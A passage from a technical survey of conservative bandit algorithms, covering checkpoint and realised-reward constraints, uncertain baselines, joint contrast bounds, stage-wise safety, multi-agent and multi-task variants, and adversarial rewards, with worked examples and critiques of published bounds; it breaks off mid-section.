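A manager may look at the figures only once a week. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also consider a constraint that has to hold only at checkpoints, every S rounds. Between checkpoints the learner may drop below the floor, provided that it can get back in time by playing the baseline. With r rounds left until the next checkpoint after the current one, an action passes if

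(pessimistic budget after playing it) + αr_l·r ≥ 0,

where r_l is again the lowest mean reward of the baseline in any round. The second term is what the baseline would add to the budget by the checkpoint.

At the start, this lets the learner play anything at all for

S0 = αr_l·S / ((1 − α)r_h + αr_l)

rounds, where r_h is the baseline's highest mean reward. If the baseline's mean is constant, S0 is simply αS. In the running example with S = 1,000, the learner can explore for 100 rounds even if every trial pays nothing, because 900 baseline rounds then earn 450, exactly the floor for round 1,000.

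In this example the learner does have to play those 900 baseline rounds. All lower bounds are still 0 after 100 trials, and playing the baseline doesn't improve the forecast for the checkpoint, because the forecast already includes those plays. The exploratory share is still 10%, as it is with a check in every round. But the trials come first, so the learner completes the 129 it needs for its first positive lower bound by round 1,029 instead of round 1,290.

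Wider spacing can eliminate fallback rounds. In the noiseless trace, Conservative UCB with this relaxed test would never fall back if the spacing were about 4,800 rounds or more, because the allowance would cover the pessimistic loss until the 0.6 action's rewards made up for it. The learner's true total would never be more than 0.15 below the floor, although the rule would permit a shortfall of up to 240 early on.

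The theorem for linear rewards shows the same pattern. Once the free start S0 exceeds a threshold, the learner departs from UCB's choice in at most

(2/(αr_l)) · max{0, r_h + c√x·log(D0·x/δ) − (αr_l/2)·x}

rounds, where x = S0 + 1, c = 4d(B√λ + 2σ + 2/3) and D0 = max{3, 2D²/λ}. Multiplying by Δ_h, the largest baseline gap, gives the regret from the constraint. Above the threshold the linear term grows faster than the square-root term, so the bound falls as the spacing increases and eventually reaches 0. Below the threshold the bound doesn't depend on S and has the same order as for a check in every round.

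The threshold is far too high to guide a choice of spacing. With the parameters from the earlier evaluation of CLUCB's bound (d = 4, α = 0.1, a baseline mean of 0.5, δ = 0.001 and the other parameters equal to 1), the bound starts to fall at a spacing of about 16 billion rounds and reaches 0 at about 51 billion. Much smaller spacings had an effect in the simulations. In runs of 20,000 rounds with ten actions, the difference in regret from UCB shrank as the spacing grew, but it didn't disappear even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the pessimistic estimate still ruled out some of UCB's choices.

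The learner has to know something about when the checks will come. Garcelon and colleagues note that knowing a minimum spacing between checks is enough. If the spacing is random with a known distribution, they note, the learner can use a suitably low quantile of that distribution. If the checks can come at any time, the learner must satisfy the constraint in every round.

### When the baseline's reward is unknown

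So far the learner has known the baseline's mean, so it has gained no information from fallback rounds. If it has to estimate that mean, every fallback round provides data, but the floor becomes uncertain.

Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound for the baseline's mean. If the learner has played the baseline n times before round t, the proposal passes when

(lower bounds of all exploratory plays and of the proposal) ≥ ((1 − α)t − n) · (upper bound of the baseline's mean).

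The floor for round t is (1 − α)t times the baseline's mean reward. If the learner has already played the baseline n times, those plays cover n times the mean, and the learner needs a value only for the remaining (1 − α)t − n baseline rewards. If n is at least (1 − α)t, the baseline plays alone meet the constraint, whatever the baseline's mean is.

In the running example, this makes no difference in the first 1,290 rounds, because all the alternatives have lower bounds of 0 and the learner still explores when n ≥ 0.9t. By round 1,290, the baseline has had 1,161 plays and its upper bound is about 0.62. Offsetting each further play of the 0.6 action then takes about four baseline plays instead of three. The published limit on fallback rounds changes only from 6L to 7L.

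For linear rewards, Kazerouni and colleagues give a modified algorithm called CLUCB2. (Garcelon and colleagues use the same name for their own, different algorithm.) It keeps three sums of feature vectors: z for the explored actions including the proposal, w for the baseline's actions in the n fallback rounds, and v for the actions the baseline would have taken in the other rounds, including the current one. The proposal passes if

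min ⟨θ, z⟩ + α · max{min ⟨θ, w⟩, n·r_l} ≥ (1 − α) · max ⟨θ, v⟩,

where each minimum or maximum over θ runs over the confidence set. The factor α appears on the left because a share 1 − α of the reward from each fallback round goes to meet that round's own floor. The learner also updates its confidence set after every round, including fallback rounds, and keeps only parameters that were in all the earlier sets.

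The bound on CLUCB2's fallback rounds is proportional to 1/(αr_l)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike CLUCB's bound, it doesn't fall when the baseline gap is large, because CLUCB2's test uses the most optimistic estimate of the baseline's reward. The proof can show only that this estimate is no higher than the optimistic estimate for the proposed action, so the baseline gap can't be used to lower the bound.

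In their proof, Kazerouni and colleagues also exclude the data from fallback rounds when they bound the uncertainty of the explored actions, because the standard lemma doesn't cover those rounds. We therefore can't tell from their bound whether learning from that data reduces the number of fallback rounds.

### Charging twice for one error

CLUCB2 minimises over θ on the left of its test and maximises over θ on the right, so it can use two different parameter values at once. This is safe but wasteful, because it can count the same uncertainty twice, once by lowering the proposal's estimated mean and once by raising the baseline's. Suppose the proposal is identical to the baseline, and the confidence set puts their common mean between 0.45 and 0.55. With α = 0.1, the test compares 0.45 with 0.9 · 0.55 = 0.495 and finds a possible loss of 0.045. But because the two means are equal, playing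 the proposal must add a tenth of the common mean, at least 0.045, to the budget.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, a preprint from September 2026, bounds the difference directly. Its algorithm, Reserve-C4B, forms the contrast vector

z = (features of the proposal) − (1 − α) · (features of the baseline),

so that ⟨θ*, z⟩ is the exact change in the budget. It then takes the minimum of ⟨θ, z⟩ over the confidence set. With ‖x‖ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) as before, and a and b for the features of the proposal and the baseline, the lower bounds are

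joint: ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β‖z‖

separate: ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β(‖a‖ + (1 − α)‖b‖).

The joint bound is never lower, by the triangle inequality.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The baseline has features (1, 0) and the proposal has features (1, 0.2). The estimate θ̂ is (0.5, 0.25), α is 0.1 and β is 3. The matrix V is diagonal with entries 900 and 100, so the learner has much more data on the first coordinate.

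| Quantity | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's mean | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Proposal's mean | 0.55 | 0.117 | 0.433 | 0.667 |
| Change in budget, joint | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

With separate bounds, the change in the budget could be as low as 0.433 − 0.9 · 0.6 = −0.107, but with the joint bound it is at least 0.039. The joint bound is tighter because the contrast vector is (0.1, 0.2), so nine-tenths of the shared first coordinate cancels, along with most of the uncertainty about that coordinate.

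In this example, each baseline play provably adds 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04 to the budget. The learner therefore needs almost three baseline plays to offset one trial of the proposal with separate bounds, while with the joint bound the trial itself adds to the budget.

The saving from a joint bound depends on how much the two actions have in common. When actions are independent and each has its own interval, as in Conservative UCB, all the means can take their worst values at once, so bounding two different actions jointly gives the same result as bounding them separately.

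### Re-evaluating past decisions

The basic version of Reserve-C4B adds each decision's lower bound to a running total and never updates that bound. The loose bounds from early decisions, when the learner had little data, therefore keep the budget lower for the rest of the run. Suppose the learner in the example had tried the same proposal ten times when V had entries of only 100 and 10. Each trial would have had a lower bound of −0.092, for a total of −0.92. Recomputed with the later matrix and the same estimate, the combined lower bound for those ten trials is +0.39.

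An extension called prefix refresh makes this correction by adding up the contrast vectors of all past decisions and the current proposal, then bounding the sum with the latest confidence set. The learner uses the higher of this bound and the running total plus the proposal's own bound. It needs both because the latest confidence set doesn't always lie inside the earlier ones, so the recalculated bound can be lower. Conservative UCB and CLUCB already re-evaluate past plays in every round. In prefix refresh, a single worst-case parameter covers the floor as well.

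The preprint tests these ideas in simulated runs of 200 rounds, with 32 new candidates each round, five dimensions and α = 0.05. Before each run, the learner received 20 observations, either of varied actions or of the baseline alone. The table gives the average share of fallback rounds over 256 runs. All four versions choose the safe action with the highest upper bound.

| Bounds | Past decisions | Varied history | Baseline-only history |
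|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Fixed | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate | Re-evaluated | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Joint | Fixed | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Joint | Re-evaluated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With a varied history, joint bounds alone remove most of the fallback rounds. With a baseline-only history, neither change reduces the count much by itself, but together they cut it from about 188 rounds in 200 to about 24. Data on the baseline provide little information about the directions in which the candidates differ from it. The learner's first trials therefore appear to lose a lot of reward, and with a fixed record it can never correct those estimates.

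In the baseline-only setting, the full method earned 1.9% more than the baseline. Unconstrained linear UCB earned 2.7% more but broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs. None of the methods with a safety test broke it in any setting.

These settings suit joint bounds. Every candidate has the same first feature as the baseline, and its feature vector differs from the baseline's by a vector of length at most 0.15, so most of the uncertainty is shared. With differences of up to 0.8, less noise and a varied history, the full method earned only about 1% more than the version with separate bounds and re-evaluation (1.414 versus 1.401 times the baseline's reward).

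*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* proves that the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ but gives no bound on regret or on the number of fallback rounds, so the improvement might be a constant factor or something larger. The preprint also points out that a tighter test admits more actions only when both tests are applied to the same history. Two learners with different tests soon collect different data, so the one with the tighter test does not necessarily earn more.

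The preprint's experiments do not cover nonlinear rewards, parameters that change over time, wrong assumptions about the noise or real retail traffic, all of which it lists as limits. According to its acknowledgments, ChatGPT helped with the writing throughout and with the analysis, code and figures in the technical sections. The preprint includes no independent replication of the simulations.

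## Guarantees in expectation, on realised reward and in every single round

Conservative UCB and CLUCB keep the learner's total mean reward above the floor in every round, except in the few runs where a confidence bound fails. Other versions of the guarantee change what has to stay above the floor, or when. In the table, μ_t is the mean of the action the learner plays in round t, and r_t is the reward it receives.

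| Guarantee | Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High probability (used so far) | μ_1 + … + μ_t ≥ (1 − α)μ0·t | Every round, in all but a share δ of runs |
| Expectation | The same inequality for the average over runs | Every round |
| Final round | The same inequality for the average over runs | Round T only |
| Realised reward | r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)μ0·t | Every round of every run |
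| Single round | μ_t ≥ (1 − α)μ0 | Every round, in all but a share δ of runs |

### On average over many runs

A company that runs the algorithm on thousands of pages may only need the average run to stay above the floor. Wu and colleagues get this guarantee from Conservative UCB by changing its settings. For a run of T rounds, they set δ = 1/T and replace α with the slightly stricter

α' = (α − δ)/(1 − δ).

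With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence bounds hold and the learner's total is at least (1 − α')μ0·t. In the remaining runs the total may be far below the floor, but it can't be negative, because no action has a negative mean. The average total is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − α')μ0·t, which equals (1 − α)μ0·t because 1 − α' = (1 − α)/(1 − δ).

In the running example with 10,000 rounds, α' is 0.0999, which raises the limit on fallback rounds by only about 0.1%. A small δ usually raises the limit more, because it widens the confidence intervals. The change in α matters only in very short runs. With 20 rounds, α' is about 0.053, and with 10 rounds it is 0, so the learner never explores.

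A guarantee in expectation is much weaker than what this algorithm achieves. Suppose a learner decides at random, once at the start, to run ordinary UCB with probability 0.1 and otherwise play the baseline forever. Its expected total reward after every round t is at least 0.9·μ0·t, so it meets the constraint in expectation. But the one run in ten that uses UCB has no protection, and the rest never learn anything.

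### Only at the end of the run

If the constraint applies only to the final total, as in the earlier case of a single checkpoint, the learner can explore as early as it likes and make up the losses later. The 2016 lower bound on regret still applies, because its proof uses only the expected total at round T.

Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm that did so well in the 2016 simulations, has only a final-round guarantee. Its user sets a target for the regret against each action separately, and the algorithm meets these targets up to constant factors. Wu and colleagues used

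- √(KT) + K/(αμ0) for each alternative;
- KT / (√(KT) + K/(αμ0)) for the baseline.

The baseline's target is always below αμ0·T, the loss the constraint allows by the end of the run. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, the targets are 280 for each alternative and about 143 for the baseline, and the final allowance is 500. But the allowance doesn't reach 143 until about round 2,860. Before then, the learner can be below the floor and still be on course to meet its target.

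However, the targets depend on μ0 and T, so the user must know both in advance. The algorithm also has no high-probability guarantee, even at the last round.

### On the rewards the learner actually receives

A start-up has to pay its debts from its actual income, so a high expected income doesn't help if the actual income is low. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) therefore requires the learner's actual total reward to stay above the floor with certainty.

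Their algorithm, GenCB, can contain any ordinary bandit algorithm. In round t, it lets that algorithm choose if

(rewards from past exploratory rounds) + μ0 · (number of past fallback rounds) ≥ (1 − α)μ0·t.

The learner plays the baseline unless its actual total reward so far already meets the floor for round t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so when the total meets that floor, it will still do so after round t even if the next reward is 0. The test uses no confidence bounds and no failure probability δ.

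Certainty depends on rewards never being negative and on the baseline always returning exactly μ0. The first assumption rules out the normally distributed noise in the original running example. The second is needed because a baseline that returned 0 or 1 at random could return 0 on the first play and break the constraint.

Du and colleagues say in a footnote that a small change lets the test also handle a baseline with random rewards in a known interval above 0. The changed test can't in general guarantee a floor of (1 − α)μ0·t, because the first baseline reward could fall below it. It can work if the floor is based on the baseline's actual rewards, since each baseline play then adds more to the learner's total reward than to the floor.

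This guarantee can require far fewer fallback rounds, although it sounds stricter. If every reward in the running example equalled its mean, GenCB would fall back at most 12 times, compared with 3,450 times for Conservative UCB. Nine of the 12 rounds cover a possible reward of 0 on the next play, and three cover the true losses from exploration. The learner can observe its actual total reward, but under a constraint on means it must also allow for the possibility that good results were luck. The test of Garcelon and colleagues also starts from actual rewards, but it has to subtract an allowance for luck.

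Luck affects GenCB in another way, because every unlucky reward reduces the budget. With rewards of 0 or 1, the total of 100 early exploratory rewards typically differs from its expected value by about 5. A shortfall of 5 takes 100 baseline plays to offset. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, a lucky learner can use its extra reward to play poor actions, so its total mean reward may drop below the floor.

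### The expected number of fallback rounds on realised reward

The count proof again starts from the last fallback round. Suppose that the learner has by then fallen back N times and explored m times. Since the test failed,

αμ0·N < (1 − α)μ0 + (regret of the m exploratory rounds) + (bad luck) − (Δ0 + αμ0)m,

where the bad luck is the total mean reward of the exploratory plays minus their total actual reward. With UCB inside, the regret grows like log m and the bad luck like √m. The last term grows in proportion to m, so the right side has a maximum that doesn't depend on T.

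Du and colleagues conclude that the expected number of fallback rounds is at most of order

[H / (αμ0(Δ0 + αμ0))] · [log(H / (αμ0(Δ0 + αμ0)))]²,

where H is the sum of 1/Δi over all alternatives worse than the best one. Multiplying by Δ0 gives the regret that the constraint adds to UCB's own. With the constants from their appendix, the bound for the running example is about 5.2 billion fallback rounds.

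Their proof has a gap. It bounds the bad luck using a failure probability of 1/τ, where τ is the last fallback round, but τ depends on the rewards and the inequality they use holds only for a failure probability fixed in advance. A different inequality closes the gap and gives a much smaller bound. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any positive a and x, the probability that the bad luck ever exceeds a·m + x is at most e^(−8ax). The largest excess over a·m is therefore at most 1/(8a) on average.

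In the running example, Δ0 + αμ0 is 0.15. Setting aside a = 0.01 of this for bad luck leaves 0.14 to offset UCB's regret:

- the bad luck contributes at most 12.5 on average;
- UCB's regret contributes at most the maximum of 120 log m − 0.14m, which is about 690;
- the remaining constants contribute less than 3.

Dividing the total of about 705 by 0.05 gives an expected count of at most about 14,100 at any horizon. Unlike Conservative UCB's expected count, GenCB's has no δT term, because GenCB's safety test doesn't use confidence bounds and its inner UCB rule keeps widening its intervals as the run goes on.

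The bound of Du and colleagues does not match the 2016 lower bound when two actions are almost equally good, although they say it does. Adding an action with mean 0.599 to the running example would raise H from 15 to about 1,015. That action would build up the budget almost as fast as the best one, so the large increase comes from the proof.

In simulations comparing GenCB with Conservative UCB, the baseline gave a reward of 0.7 and the alternatives had mean rewards evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2. The simulations used 24, 72 and 144 alternatives, with α between 0.05 and 0.15 and 50 runs per setting. GenCB had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB, and its extra regret over ordinary UCB stopped growing after the early phase. But the two conservative algorithms enforce different constraints, so part of the difference in regret comes from the easier test that realised rewards allow.

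The same paper covers investors who dislike fluctuations. It scores an action by ρ times its mean, minus its variance, and applies the floor to the score of the learner's whole reward record. Switching between actions with different means adds variance, so even a baseline play can lower this score. The guarantee therefore requires αρμ0 above 2. In the running example, ρ would have to exceed 40, so the investor would have to care much more about the mean than the variance.

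### Why independent actions rule out a guarantee in every single round

A high total reward doesn't help a patient who received a harmful treatment. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) give clinical trials as one reason to require each action's mean reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under this rule, the learner can't use budget built up from baseline plays to try a risky action.

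For independent actions, this makes learning impossible. An alternative the learner has never tried has a lower confidence bound of 0, which is below the running example's floor of 0.45, so the learner cannot play it. Playing the baseline gives no information about the alternative, so its lower bound stays at 0.

No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose all four alternatives had mean 0. Playing any of them would break the constraint, so the learner may do so with probability at most δ over the whole run. Until it first plays one, it observes only baseline rewards, which have the same distribution in the running example. It therefore plays an alternative with probability at most δ there too. With δ = 1/10,000, it plays the baseline in all 10,000 rounds of almost every run and has a regret of about 1,000.

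If the guarantee applied only to the average over the learner's own random choices, the learner could play an untried action with probability α in any round and the baseline otherwise, and the expected mean would still be at least (1 − α)μ0. The single-round guarantee rules this out because it applies to the action the learner actually plays. With linear rewards, though, a weighted average of two actions can itself be an action.

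### Small random changes to the baseline action

Moradipari and colleagues assume that the available actions form a convex set, so any point between two actions is also an action. A dose or a price can be adjusted this way, but a company can't usually show a page that is 97% one design and 3% another. They also assume every vector of length up to 1 is an available action. The learner knows the baseline's mean reward r_b in each round.

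The learner begins by playing

(1 − ρ) · (baseline action) + ρ · ζ,

where ζ is a random vector and ρ is a small fixed number. Khezeli and Bitar introduced this idea in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019). If ζ has length 1 and θ* has length at most B, the mean reward of ζ is at least −B. The perturbed action therefore has a mean of at least (1 − ρ)r_b − ρB, which reaches the floor of (1 − α)r_b if

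ρ ≤ αr_b / (r_b + B).

With α = 0.1, r_b = 0.5 and B = 1, the largest safe value of ρ is 1/30. Each play changes the baseline action only slightly, but over many rounds the random changes cover every direction, so the learner can estimate all of θ*.

Their main algorithm, SCLTS (stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling), decides in each round when to go further.

1. It computes the same kind of estimate θ̂ and confidence set as CLUCB, using the data from all past rounds.
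2. It finds the safe set, which contains every action whose mean is at least (1 − α)r_b for all parameters in the confidence set.
3. It draws a random parameter vector near θ̂ and finds the safe action with the highest reward under that vector. Drawing the parameter at random is known as Thompson sampling.
4. It plays this action if the safe set is not empty and the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least (2Dβ/(Δ_l + αr_l))². Otherwise it plays the perturbed baseline.

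The smallest eigenvalue of V measures how much data the learner has in the direction it knows least about. The condition in step 4 ensures that the safe set contains the best action. The lowest mean that the confidence set allows for the best action is below its true mean by at most 2Dβ divided by the square root of this eigenvalue, which is at most Δ_l + αr_l when the condition holds. The best action beats the baseline by at least Δ_l, so even this worst-case mean is no more than αr_l below the baseline's. Without the condition, the learner could keep choosing among safe but poor actions, and the usual regret analysis would not apply.

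A second version, SCLUCB, chooses the safe action with the highest upper bound. Its regret is of order d√T·log T, the same as for unconstrained linear UCB. The Thompson version has a slightly larger regret bound, √T·(log T)^1.5 for a fixed dimension, but is easier to compute. Moradipari and colleagues also adapt the method to a baseline with unknown rewards and to a constraint on a separate quantity with its own unknown parameter.

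### How many perturbed baseline rounds the learner needs

A fallback round now means one in which the learner plays the perturbed baseline. Unlike an ordinary fallback round, it gives the learner new information, and the proof bounding the number of fallback rounds relies on this.

The random part of each fallback round adds ρ²s² to V in every direction on average, where s² is the smallest variance of ζ in any direction. For ζ uniform on the unit sphere, s² is 1/d. Plays of other actions can't reduce V. After N fallback rounds, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least ρ²s²N minus a random deviation of order √N. In the last fallback round it was still below the threshold, because otherwise the safe set would have contained the best action and the learner would have played from it. Hence, with high probability,

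ρ²s²N − h√(8N·log(d/δ)) ≤ (2Dβ/(Δ_l + αr_l))²,

where h = 2ρ(1 − ρ)D + 2ρ². The right side is proportional to β², which grows like d·log T. Solving for N shows that the number of fallback rounds is at most of order log T, as Moradipari and colleagues claim.

Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, give an explicit solution to this inequality. Their solution omits a term under a square root, which can make the limit too small by a factor of up to four but doesn't change its order.

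The logarithm comes with very large constants. Suppose d = 4, α = 0.1, δ = 0.001, the baseline reward is 0.5, the baseline gap is 0.1, all other parameters are 1, and the baseline action is the same in every round. With ρ = 1/30, each fallback round adds only about 0.00028 to the smallest eigenvalue, which has to reach a threshold in the tens of thousands. The learner would therefore first leave the perturbed baseline after about 135 million rounds.

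CLUCB's bound for similar parameters is just as large, but CLUCB starts exploring within a few dozen rounds. In SCLTS the threshold is part of the algorithm, so the learner does wait that long. A baseline that varies from round to round would shorten the wait, because its changes provide data in more directions. Larger perturbations would also shorten it. As the confidence set shrinks, the learner could prove that a larger ρ is safe, but the algorithm keeps ρ at its initial value.

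Moradipari and colleagues compare the log T baseline plays in their analysis with the √T in Khezeli and Bitar's. They describe Khezeli and Bitar's learner as greedy, meaning it plays the action that currently looks best whenever it isn't exploring around the baseline. Almost all its deliberate exploration therefore has to come from perturbed baseline plays. A UCB or Thompson learner also explores in its other rounds, so it can use fewer baseline plays.

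The improvement in the count doesn't lower the order of the total regret, which is √T·log T for both SCLUCB and the greedy algorithm. Khezeli and Bitar bound the expected regret, while the later paper bounds the regret with high probability. The later paper's analysis is more general because Khezeli and Bitar's proof requires the action set to be an ellipsoid.

### A network of learners

Afsharrad and colleagues extend SCLUCB to N agents that exchange messages only with their neighbours. Each agent has its own reward parameter, but the goal is to find the action that is best for the average of these parameters. In each episode, a randomly chosen agent picks either an action from its safe set or a perturbed baseline action. All agents play it and then repeat it while they share their observations. The safety check uses the baseline's reward at the start of the episode, so the repeated action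 may break the constraint if the baseline improves while the agents are communicating.

The paper gives a regret bound of order (d/√N)·√T, apart from logarithms and a factor for communication that is smaller in well-connected networks. This suggests that 100 agents have a tenth of the regret of one. But the bound is proportional to the confidence radius

(σ/√N)·√(d · log(…)) + √λ·B + D/√λ,

and only the first term falls as N grows. The other two add up to at least 2√(BD) for any choice of λ. With the settings from the paper's simulations, they come to about 3.5, while the first term is only about 0.06 even for a single agent.

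The measured estimation errors also level off as the number of agents grows. After 1,000 rounds, the average error was 0.00326 with one agent, 0.00106 with ten, 0.000554 with 100 and 0.000517 with 1,000. Going from one agent to ten reduced the error by about the predicted factor of √10, but going from 100 to 1,000 reduced it by only about 7%.

In the other simulations, with two-dimensional actions and 20,000 rounds, regret was lower in better-connected networks and for larger α, and the expected reward always stayed above the floor. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the learner played conservative actions at first and then switched to UCB actions, which is hard to reconcile with the printed threshold. The average of 100 parameter vectors drawn from the unit disc typically has a length of about 0.07, so no action has a mean reward much above 0.07. This makes the threshold at least about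 9,700. The smallest eigenvalue has to reach that threshold before the switch, and it can grow by at most 0.5 per play. The switch therefore couldn't happen before about round 19,400, so the simulations may have used a smaller threshold.

### Many related tasks

Lin and Moothedath consider a learner that handles many related tasks at once, such as recommending films to several groups of users. Each task has its own d-dimensional parameter vector, but all the vectors lie in an unknown subspace of much lower dimension p, so data from one task help with the others.

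The Safe-AltGDmin algorithm sets the length of its fallback phase in advance. For the first √T rounds of each task, it plays baseline actions with random perturbations. It then uses gradient descent to estimate the shared subspace and each task's position in it. From then on, it plays the action it estimates to be best and updates the estimate at the end of each later phase. A run of 10,000 rounds starts with 100 fallback rounds per task, and a run of a million starts with 1,000.

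After the opening block, the algorithm has no safety test. The guarantee depends on the estimates being accurate enough by then, which the theorem ensures only if each phase contains enough data. How much is enough depends on unspecified constants and on properties of the unknown parameters, so a user can't check beforehand whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the algorithm can't return to the baseline.

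The proof also assumes that feature vectors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The authors acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses actions by their estimated reward. In the first phase, the assumption would also make baseline rewards negative about half the time. The baseline would then fail its own constraint, because 1 − α times a negative reward is higher than the reward itself.

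For k tasks, the regret bound is of order σ_max·√(pkT), where σ_max is the largest singular value of the matrix of task parameters. The paper treats σ_max as a constant and concludes that regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks. But the paper also assumes that the parameter vectors don't shrink as tasks are added, so σ_max grows at least like √(k/p). The bound then grows in proportion to k. It would still be better than the bound for solving each task separately, which is of order kd√T, because it avoids the factor d.

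A more basic problem is that Lin and Moothedath's proof outline doesn't establish the √T bound. It sums the regret over all rounds as if it were zero-mean noise, whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but regret in a single round is never negative, so no terms can cancel.

Their simulations tested Safe-AltGDmin with 100 tasks in 100 dimensions, a two-dimensional shared subspace and ten actions per round. The baseline was the fifth-best action. Two multi-task methods without a constraint had lower regret but fell below the floor many times. Neither Safe-AltGDmin nor SCLTS, run separately for each task, had any violations, but SCLTS had higher regret. On data derived from MovieLens film ratings, with five tasks, Safe-AltGDmin did better than the other methods and again had no violations.

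These were easy conditions for a method that relies on accurate early estimates. The noise had a variance of only one millionth, and each run had four phases of 50 rounds, so the opening block took up a quarter of the run.

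## Adversarial rewards and fixed limits on loss against the baseline

The guarantees so far assume that each action has a fixed mean reward. But clicks on a landing page may shift with the season or with competitors' offers, so the best page one month may be the worst the next. The adversarial model allows any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, and its guarantees must hold even for the sequence that is worst for the learner.

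In this model the learner has to randomise. If it chose between two actions by a deterministic rule, an adversary that knew the rule could, in each round, assign reward 0 to the action the learner was about to play and 1 to the other. The learner would earn nothing, while one of the two actions would have earned at least half the maximum. The learner can therefore draw its action at random after the adversary has set the rewards for the round. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single action in hindsight.

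### The safe-playing strategy

Wu and colleagues study an adversarial version of the problem in which the baseline still gives a known, fixed reward μ0 in every round and only the alternatives' rewards are arbitrary. The constraint applies to the rewards the learner actually receives. The paper's strategy uses the test that GenCB later applied to random rewards. If the learner's total reward before round t is at least (1 − α)μ0·t, an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm, called the base algorithm, chooses what to play in that round. Otherwise, the learner plays the baseline. As with GenCB, the constraint holds with certainty.

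The regret bound needs a base algorithm whose own regret stays below some limit R̂_t after every number of rounds t, with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit must grow more slowly than t. It must also hold when rewards depend on the algorithm's past choices, because those choices affect which later rounds it gets to play. Wu and colleagues then prove that the total regret after T rounds is at most

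t0 + R̂_T,

where t0 is the last round t for which αμ0·t ≤ R̂_t + μ0. The proof again looks at the last fallback round, τ.

1. Suppose the base algorithm chose in m of the τ − 1 earlier rounds. The baseline is one of its actions and would have earned μ0·m in those rounds, so the base algorithm earned at least μ0·m − R̂_m.
2. The other τ − 1 − m rounds were fallback rounds and earned μ0 each. The learner's total before round τ is therefore at least μ0(τ − 1) − R̂_m.
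3. The test failed in round τ, so this total is below (1 − α)μ0·τ. Rearranging gives αμ0·τ < R̂_m + μ0. Since R̂_m is at most R̂_τ, round τ comes no later than t0.
4. There are thus at most t0 fallback rounds, and each loses at most 1. The remaining rounds lose at most R̂_T in total.

If R̂_t = C√t, solving αμ0·t = C√t gives t0 ≈ C²/(αμ0)². For standard algorithms, C² is of order K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ0)², compared with K/(αμ0) when rewards are random. In the running example, where αμ0 = 0.05 and K = 4, these expressions equal 1,600 and 80.

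The published constants make the bound much larger. Wu and colleagues use an algorithm by Gergely Neu, for which

R̂_t = 7√(Kt log K) · log(4t²/δ).

With δ = 1/10,000, t0 is then about 265 million rounds. For random rewards with the means of the running example, the last fallback round comes no later than about round 36,000.

### Where the extra factor enters

With random rewards, the number of fallback rounds is at most of order K/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)). This bound falls as the baseline gap Δ0 grows, so the regret from these rounds is at most of order K/(αμ0).

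An adversary can break this link by giving the alternatives slightly lower rewards than the baseline whenever the learner explores, so that exploration never builds up a surplus. The number of fallback rounds is then of order K/(αμ0)², the same as when Δ0 = 0. In the fallback rounds, the adversary can set the alternatives' rewards to 1, so that each of these rounds adds 1 − μ0 to the regret.

To do this, the adversary has to know which rounds will be fallback rounds. An adversary that can react to past rewards does know, because the test depends only on those rewards. If the base algorithm can lose an amount of order √(Kt) to the baseline, such an adversary can push the extra regret up to order K/(αμ0)². In that case, a sharper analysis of the same strategy would not remove the factor.

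Wu and colleagues left open whether the factor comes from their algorithm, from their analysis or from the problem itself. A partial answer follows from an algorithm that Lattimore (2015) analyses in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. It is a version of Exp3, a standard adversarial method that keeps a weight on each action and draws actions in proportion to the weights. After each draw, it lowers the weight of the action it played according to the loss (1 minus the reward) divided by the probability of that draw. Lattimore's version starts with extra weight on a favoured action. Let M = K + 1 be the number of actions including the baseline, η the learning rate and ρ_i the starting weight of action i, with all starting weights adding up to 1. The expected regret against action i after t rounds is at most

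ηMt + (1/η) · log(1/ρ_i).

Lattimore chooses η and the weights to meet a limit at the final round. Another choice meets the percentage constraint in every round, on average over the learner's random draws. With η = αμ0/(2M) and a starting weight of exp(−(αμ0)²/(4M)) on the baseline, the expected loss against the baseline is at most

αμ0·t/2 + αμ0/2,

which never exceeds the allowance of αμ0·t. The regret against each alternative is at most αμ0·t/2 plus 2M/(αμ0) times a logarithm. After a number of rounds of order M log M/(αμ0)², the unused part of the allowance is large enough to cover anything that ordinary Exp3 with a decreasing learning rate could lose from then on, and the learner can switch to it. Its extra regret up to that point is of order K/(αμ0), apart from logarithms.

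So adversarial rewards alone don't force the extra factor if the constraint only has to hold in expectation. This calculation doesn't settle the original question, where the learner's actual rewards must stay above the floor in every run. The later papers discussed below change the constraint and don't address that case.

### A fixed limit instead of a percentage

Under a percentage constraint, the allowed loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, T. In the running example it reaches 50,000 after a million rounds. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to this because they want a limit that doesn't grow with T.

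Motivated by repeated games, Müller and colleagues ask whether a player can risk only a constant expected loss and still win an amount proportional to T from a weak opponent. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. A learning algorithm would soon exploit that opponent, but it could lose an amount of order √T against a stronger one.

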